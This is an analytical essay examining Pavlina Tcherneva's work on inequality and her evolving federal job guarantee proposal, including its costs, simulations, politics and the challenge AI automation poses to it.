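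Rose was replying to Saez, who had reported that the top 1 percent took nearly all the growth of 2009–12, but the reply applies equally to Tcherneva's chart. Rose argued that those years captured a "bounce-back" from the crash and that a measure based on shares of growth exaggerates small changes. Rose did not deny that inequality had risen greatly since 1980 or claim that it had begun a long decline. Both sides were therefore right about the years they had chosen. The Roosevelt Institute's *Four Ways to Prune a Rose* (2015) accepted Rose's arithmetic but objected that the study ignored wealth.

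Tcherneva thought the worst part of Leonhardt's article was its conclusion that taxes and benefits were the remedy. In her view, that remedy would not change the labour market that had produced the inequality.

### The 2026 update

Tcherneva updated the chart for the Levy Institute's anniversary conference in May 2026, replacing 2009–12 with the whole expansion of 2009–2019 and adding 2020–2024. The vertical axis now runs from 0 to 80 percent, so no group loses income in any expansion. Her earlier charts showed the top 10 percent receiving nearly all the growth of 2001–07, which would not fit on this axis, so she has apparently changed or revised her income figures.

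The new chart is less stark than the one that made her famous, but her language is no milder. The chart's title in *After the Wreckage* refers to "runaway inequality" since COVID, and Tcherneva argues that rising prices cancelled out the small pay increases of those years. Unless 2024 proves to be a peak, the last bar covers only part of an expansion, as did the earlier bar that stopped at 2012.

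### From the chart to direct hiring

Tcherneva blames the trend on the way governments fight recessions. They use tax cuts, bank rescues and general spending to raise investment and growth, and expect employment to follow. Asset prices and profits recover early, which helps people who own shares or receive them as pay. Firms then hire the most employable workers, and demand may never rise enough for them to hire the rest. She calls this "top-down" policy. In a weak economy she still prefers general stimulus to spending cuts, but she favors a "bottom-up" alternative, the job guarantee, with jobs in public agencies, nonprofits and social enterprises. She expects this to raise the lowest incomes faster than the highest.

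For readers who do not mind inequality itself, she adds that families whose pay stagnated borrowed to keep spending, and that their debts helped bring on the 2008 crisis.

She cites a change in policy as historical evidence. In the 2015 Levy Economics Institute note, she writes that after the war public works were a normal response to a slump, wages rose with productivity, and finance earned 7 to 15 percent of corporate profits. By 2015 finance earned about 30 percent, and lost jobs were taking longer to come back after each recession. She also wants higher top tax rates, but thinks they would do more to lower the highest incomes than to raise other incomes.

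The timing only partly supports her argument. The bottom 90 percent's share was already falling in the 1950s and 1960s, well before the turn she describes. The postwar decades also had no job guarantee, so broadly shared growth is possible without one. Better evidence comes from the late 1990s, when unemployment was low, real wages rose and the bottom group's share ticked up. This suggests that full employment matters a good deal. But that boom came from private hiring, so it doesn't show that the government has to do the hiring.

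The chart is also poorly suited to judging a job guarantee, because it omits recessions, when the policy has most of its effect. Suppose a worker earning $50,000 loses her job, has no earnings for a while, and then returns to the same pay. Her return adds $50,000 to the chart's growth for the bottom 90 percent. If she could have moved to a public job at $40,000, the recovery would add only $10,000. A successful programme could therefore reduce the bottom group's measured share of growth in an expansion. Winship's peak-to-peak comparison would avoid this problem and still capture any lasting rise in wages if private employers had to compete with the public offer.

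### What she did for Sanders

Tcherneva was urging Bernie Sanders to adopt the job guarantee before any document links her to his presidential campaign. On 17 August 2015, she wrote in *Why Bernie Sanders Should Add a Job Guarantee to His Policy Agenda* (Tcherneva 2015) that "now he should add the Job Guarantee" to his list of issues. The article appeared on New Economic Perspectives, a blog founded by Stephanie Kelton, an MMT economist at UMKC.

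In January 2016, Tcherneva was one of 170 people who signed a letter backing Sanders's plans for Wall Street. The letter, *Economists and Financial Experts in Favor of Sen. Sanders' Wall St. Reforms* (Reich, Hockett and colleagues, 2016), called for breaking up the biggest banks and separating commercial from investment banking again. The campaign released it along with a television advertisement (Sanders campaign, *Experts Back Sanders' Wall Street Reform Plan*). Her signature shows that she supported the plan, but not that she helped write it or held a post with the campaign.

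The evidence that she did more comes from biographical notes. Her website says she "worked with" the 2016 campaign after her research on inequality had drawn national attention. The Next System Project's *Pavlina Tcherneva* and a speaker profile from Bloomberg TV Bulgaria both use the word "consulted". None of the three gives her a title, says when she began or finished, or names a subject she advised on. She probably did advise the campaign, most likely on inequality and job creation, but any influence on a particular campaign policy is undocumented.

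Kelton's role is much clearer. She was chief economist for the Democratic staff of the Senate Budget Committee in 2015 and then a senior economic adviser to the campaign, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Stephanie A. Kelton*. About a year before the election, Jiang reported in the *Yale Daily News* that Kelton had presented Sanders's main economic policies to students, including a $15 minimum wage. She was still speaking as an adviser in a July 2016 interview, which Naked Capitalism published as *Is it Time for a New Deal Federal Jobs Program?* (2016). The interviewer had earlier asked Sanders about a 1930s-style direct federal jobs programme, and believed nobody had asked him this on camera before.

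## The job guarantee proposal, from the 2020 book to the 2026 revision

Tcherneva had worked out a detailed plan for direct hiring before the idea reached presidential politics. She published a design for the United States as a Levy Institute working paper in April 2018 and *The Case for a Job Guarantee* in 2020. The programme in the 2018 paper was a safety net that would shrink as private firms hired. By 2026 she wanted it to help staff a rebuilt public sector and no longer aimed to keep it small.

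### Who would get a job, and who would provide it

Anyone of legal working age could apply, including people who already had a job but wanted a better one. The offer would go to individuals, so two adults in the same family could each take a place, unlike in Plan Jefes. A full-time job would pay $15 an hour, or $31,200 a year, plus benefits such as health insurance, childcare and paid leave, worth another fifth of the wage. Participation would be voluntary, but participants would give up unemployment benefit. Employers could dismiss workers who did not turn up or who endangered others, but only after trying to help them, and dismissed workers could reapply later.

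Other proposals of the time were much narrower. The Hamilton Project (2019), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, contrasted the Levy plan with one by the economist David Neumark, who wanted to use a fixed budget to subsidise private-sector wages for low-income households in very poor areas.

Under Tcherneva's plan, the federal government would pay for the projects and local bodies would run them. Towns would survey their needs, and existing unemployment offices would keep a bank of projects ready to start. Cities, schools, nonprofits and cooperatives would be the legal employers. Private firms could take part only through apprenticeships. If local groups proposed too few projects, the Department of Labor would have to find more.

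Tcherneva calls the programme a "National Care Act" because the work would be caring for the environment, communities and people. A conservation group could take on anyone at short notice to repair trails, clear invasive plants and monitor eels and herring. In a former mining town, crews could turn an abandoned pit into a lake and replant the land around it. Schools could use more classroom assistants and after-school staff.

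In her 2018 working paper *The Job Guarantee and the Economics of Fear*, Tcherneva rejected as alarmist the claims that a job guarantee would be unproductive and impossible to manage. She pointed to public jobs programmes around the world that had no trouble finding useful things to do. A whole country plausibly has enough trails to repair and enough old people who need visitors, but a particular town is less likely to have suitable projects ready in the week its factory closes. Tcherneva suggests that newly unemployed people could shadow teachers, nurses or librarians until something better comes up. That could be good training for a few people, but for several hundred at once in a small town it would effectively be make-work.

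Tcherneva's best evidence that a job guarantee could be administered is that earlier programmes started quickly. The New Deal jobs programmes of the 1930s were running within four months, and Plan Jefes within six. Paying for supervision looks like a bigger problem. Her budget sets aside 25 percent of labour costs for materials and administration, or $9,360 per full-time worker. If a supervisor costs $60,000 a year and looks after ten people, supervision takes $6,000 of each worker's allowance and leaves $3,360 for tools, transport and premises. That might be enough for a park crew but probably not for one insulating houses. The organisations running the projects would have to pay anything above the limit, and Tcherneva suggests that they might also contribute 15 percent of the funding. The poorest towns would have the least money to cover these costs, even though they would have the most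 people to place. She also argues that any extra administrators the programme needed would add to employment, but this is a weak defence because wasteful hiring would add to it too.

The funding has a related weakness. Tcherneva models it on disaster relief, so Congress would vote a basic sum each year and top it up when unemployment rose. The programme is supposed to expand automatically, but in a deep recession it could run out of money, and newly unemployed people would have to wait for Congress to pass an emergency bill. A standing legal commitment to pay for every job, like the one behind Social Security pensions, would suit her purposes better.

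### What it would cost

Tcherneva's recent work mentions a base wage of $20 an hour. A full-time job at that rate, 2,080 hours a year, pays $41,600, so ten million such jobs would cost $416 billion in wages. Adding benefits and materials at her 2018 rates brings the total to $624 billion. The government would recover some of this through taxes and lower spending on public benefits, but estimating how much requires a model of the whole economy.

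Tcherneva and four co-authors produced such an estimate in *Public Service Employment* (Wray, Dantas and colleagues, 2018). They used the Fair model, a set of equations fitted to past US data, to forecast 2018 to 2027 with and without a job guarantee. In their simulation, the programme reaches full size within about a year and pays $15 an hour for an average of 32 hours a week. Spending on benefits and materials follows Tcherneva's design. In the main results, the Federal Reserve does not raise interest rates in response.

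In May 2026 Tcherneva presented newer results from a Levy Institute model. Her slides omit the model's assumptions, including the wage and number of participants, and the institute does not appear to have published the underlying study.

| | Wray and colleagues, smaller programme | Wray and colleagues, larger programme | Tcherneva, 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the programme at its peak | 11.6 million | 15.4 million | Not given |
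| Added private jobs | Up to 3.3 million | Up to 4.2 million | 1.2–2.5 million |
| Net cost to the federal budget, as a share of GDP | 0.8–1.1%, before interest | 1.1–1.5%, before interest | 0.8–1.5% on average, 1.9% at its peak |
| Effect on prices | Adds at most 0.63 points to annual inflation | Adds at most 0.74 points to annual inflation | Not given |

The slides show the programme raising GDP by 2.8 to 5.7 percent in current dollars but by only 0.8 to 1.7 percent after inflation. As a rough calculation, this gap implies that prices would be about 2 to 4 percent higher, on average, than without the programme. That is a higher level of prices, not extra inflation every year. Many people would accept this in exchange for ending involuntary unemployment, but someone on a fixed income would still notice it.

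The 2018 inflation figures depend heavily on how much the programme raises other people's pay. Wray and colleagues assumed that the average private wage would rise by 20 percent of the gap between the programme's pay and benefits and those of a minimum-wage job. They intended this assumption to be more likely to overstate inflation than understate it. But they drew the programme's workers only from the unemployed, part-timers who wanted more hours and people outside the labour force. They left out anyone who might quit a badly paid full-time job to join, and Tcherneva's later work is largely about those people.

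### From safety net to labour standard

*The Death of the Social Contract and the Enshittification of Jobs* (Tcherneva, 2025) takes the word "enshittification" from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses it for the way online platforms attract people with a good service and then make it worse once they cannot easily leave. Tcherneva thinks something similar happened to American jobs. After the Second World War, government and large employers promised secure work and rising pay but never guaranteed anyone a job. From the 1970s, employers began to offer less, and policymakers used unemployment to hold down inflation, so workers had nowhere better to go.

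A job guarantee would give workers another option. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva gives the example of an Uber driver who could instead run a meals-on-wheels service with regular hours and full benefits. Uber would have to offer better terms to keep its drivers. She writes that private employers "must compete or lose workers" and says this is the intended effect.

In the 2018 simulation report, Tcherneva and her co-authors warned that the programme should not pull people out of existing private jobs. In her paper of the same month, she already expected firms to match the programme's pay and benefits, so the later position is partly a change of emphasis. But it could greatly change the size of the programme. According to her May 2026 slides, about 24 percent of working Americans are hourly workers earning less than $20 an hour. With roughly 160 million people in work, that is close to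 40 million. If a quarter of them switched to a public job at $20, the programme would gain about 10 million people whom the 2018 simulation did not count. Many more would probably stay in their current jobs at higher pay, and their employers would cover the cost from profits or higher prices.

The right to leave for a job at the base wage helps some workers much more than others. Tcherneva rightly lists noncompete agreements among the causes of bad jobs. But a nurse whose agreement rules out every other hospital in town would gain very little from the offer of a job at $20 an hour, and would be helped more by a ban on such agreements.

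*After the Wreckage* (April 2026) breaks more openly with the earlier design. Tcherneva writes that presenting the job guarantee as a cushion against recessions "was useful but is no longer sufficient". Wage theft, unpredictable hours and missing benefits are problems in booms as well as slumps, and a programme that mainly fights recessions does not deal with them. She also drops the aim, which she had shared, of making the programme as small as possible. She argues that this aim made sense when the rest of the public sector had enough staff. After decades of cuts, and the deeper federal cuts of 2025, she wants the programme to build and staff clinics, nursing homes, nurseries and flood defences, and she wants government offices fully staffed.

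Tcherneva gives striking figures on understaffing, such as the 350 federal investigators who check the safety of about 500,000 trucking companies. Her evidence that government is efficient is more mixed. She points out that the Social Security Administration's running costs are about 1 percent of what it pays out, against 12.4 percent for private insurers, but paying pensions is much simpler than checking medical bills. Congress could also hire more safety investigators without a job guarantee. Tcherneva answers that a legal guarantee would oblige the government to keep funding useful work, but her case for better public services would be just as good without one.

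She says this change of mind began in Argentina. Plan Jefes had grown from the bottom up, with participants helping to design it. Its projects met neighbourhood needs, which convinced her that the jobs were not "lesser" ones. She later studied programmes in India, France and South Africa, and found that guaranteed jobs were hard to tell from ordinary public services in practice. She now says that such programmes fell short because governments underfunded them and never meant them to last, not because of abuse or shirking. That explanation is too kind to Plan Jefes, given the vote-buying and absenteeism she had described earlier.

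The change was also gradual. In 2024 Tcherneva reissued a 2022 paper whose title still called the job guarantee "MMT's Proposal for Full Employment and Price Stability".

### Can a large programme still shrink in a boom?

In the 2018 design, employers could not use the programme to replace their regular staff. A library, for example, could not lay off its librarians and rehire them at federal expense. The rule would cover layoffs, but probably not a school district that let a classroom assistant retire and then asked the programme for a new one. Tcherneva answered that if a job proved essential, the district should put it on its own payroll, but that is the expense the district would be trying to avoid.

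By 2026 she had stopped defending the boundary, writing that a clear separation is neither possible nor necessary because "a job is a job". She would also pay prevailing wages "where applicable", with the base wage as a floor. That would protect regular staff from being undercut, though local governments would still have good reason to move them onto the federal budget.

Paying prevailing wages creates a problem for price stability, which depends on people leaving the programme when firms want to hire them. The 2018 design set a single modest wage, which gave people with better prospects a reason to leave. Wray and colleagues rejected higher rates for skilled workers because the programme would then compete with private employers for them. A care worker who earns the prevailing wage, with free childcare and secure hours, has little reason to leave in a boom, and the people she looks after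 need her as much then as in a slump.

The two aims are compatible if the government keeps the two kinds of job separate. A hypothetical programme might employ 9 million people in permanent services at going rates and 3 million in short-notice projects at the base wage. If half of the 3 million left for private firms in a boom, the whole programme would shrink by only an eighth, but firms would gain 1.5 million workers and the government would stop paying their wages, just as if the programme consisted only of the short-notice projects. The 9 million would in effect be ordinary public employees. Their pay would rise with private wages, so it could not anchor prices, and if the economy were near capacity, the government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to make room for them. Tcherneva's argument about prices therefore depends on a distinction between the two kinds of job that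 she no longer makes.

Neither the simulations nor Argentina's experience settles whether this would work. Wray and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast contains nothing like a normal business cycle, so the model doesn't test the programme in a real boom. Tcherneva cites the steady fall in enrolment in Plan Jefes as Argentina recovered, but the transfers to other schemes and the falling value of the pay would probably have cut enrolment even without a recovery.

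### Political support and opposition

In 2018 the job guarantee briefly became fashionable among Democrats. The Progressive Policy Institute listed three possible presidential candidates who supported it: Kirsten Gillibrand, Cory Booker and Bernie Sanders. Booker drafted a bill to try it in up to 15 places. In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a national programme paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A 2026 bill, H.R. 7566, proposes a federal pilot.

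The Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave the classic reason to doubt that such a policy can last. He argued in a 1943 essay that business leaders would oppose permanent full employment, even if it raised their profits, because they would lose the power that the threat of dismissal gives them. A survey that Tcherneva cites fits his argument rather well. In it, 53 percent of the American public thought the government should provide jobs for people who cannot find private ones, but only 8 percent of the richest households agreed.

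Tcherneva replies that the obstacle is serious but not insurmountable. Her examples are Scandinavia and Japan, which kept unemployment very low for decades after the war, and India's rural employment guarantee. By her own account, the Scandinavian and Japanese arrangements ended when governments turned to free-market policies, and India has since legislated to replace its programme. The examples show that a country can keep such a policy for a generation, but they also support Kalecki more than she allows.

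### AI and the future of useful work

In 2018 Tcherneva was relaxed about automation. She wrote that technology destroys some jobs and creates others, and that people would still want human teachers and hospice nurses. She added that "robots cannot vote", meaning that a society can choose to keep people in work whatever machines can do. By April 2026 she sounded more worried. She listed "the relentless advance of AI displacing entire sectors" among the lasting pressures on working families and said it was making jobs more precarious.

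In her 2025 paper, she also notes that many people think the AI investment boom is a bubble, and warns that it could end in a crisis worse than that of 2008. If it did, the older case for the job guarantee, as a cushion in a slump, would matter a great deal. She also argues that companies use AI to make essential services worse. Her examples are electricity companies that use demand forecasts to justify surge prices, landlords who automate fees and eviction filings, health insurers that use algorithms to assess claims and steer doctors towards cheaper treatment, and chatbots that keep customers away from anyone who could help. These examples are plausible, but she cites no evidence for them, and an electricity company can use the same forecasts to prevent blackouts. She does not discuss AI alignment or catastrophic risk in any of these papers, and does not seem to have taken a public position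 on either.

The hardest case for Tcherneva's proposal is an economy in which AI does most useful work better and more cheaply than people can. Suppose machines can insulate a house for $2,000, while a job guarantee crew would charge $6,000 and make more mistakes. The town could still hire the crew, but it would pay an extra $4,000 for the job's benefit to the workers, and the residents would get a colder house. Tcherneva promises that everyone can have a job and that every job will be useful, but in this economy she could keep that promise only through work where people want a human being for their own sake. Some care work qualifies, since a lonely man may prefer a human visitor to a better-informed machine. But such work would have to employ a large part of the population, and not everyone is suited to it.

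Her argument about competition would fail as well. Being able to quit gives workers power only if their employer needs them, and an employer with a cheaper machine would not. A higher wage floor would give employers even more reason to use the machine. The programme would also stop acting as a buffer, because few people would leave it for private jobs and it would grow year after year. If AI were scarce or expensive to run, companies would use it first where it had the greatest advantage, and there would still be paid work for people, though it might not pay enough to live on.

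In *On AI* (2026), Gene Sperling, who worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, argues that full employment should be the goal if AI causes major job losses. He complains that Silicon Valley promoted basic income as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it. This objection is good as long as there is still plenty of useful work for people to do, and a job guarantee could then help people whose jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive.

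The argument for a job guarantee is less convincing if most people are out of work. Tcherneva cites research that attributes 85 to 93 percent of the harm of unemployment to things other than lost income, but that research dates from 1995, when most people of working age had jobs. Unemployment would probably carry less shame if it were common. People would still want company and something to do, and public projects could provide both. But there would be much less reason to make a decent income depend on taking part.
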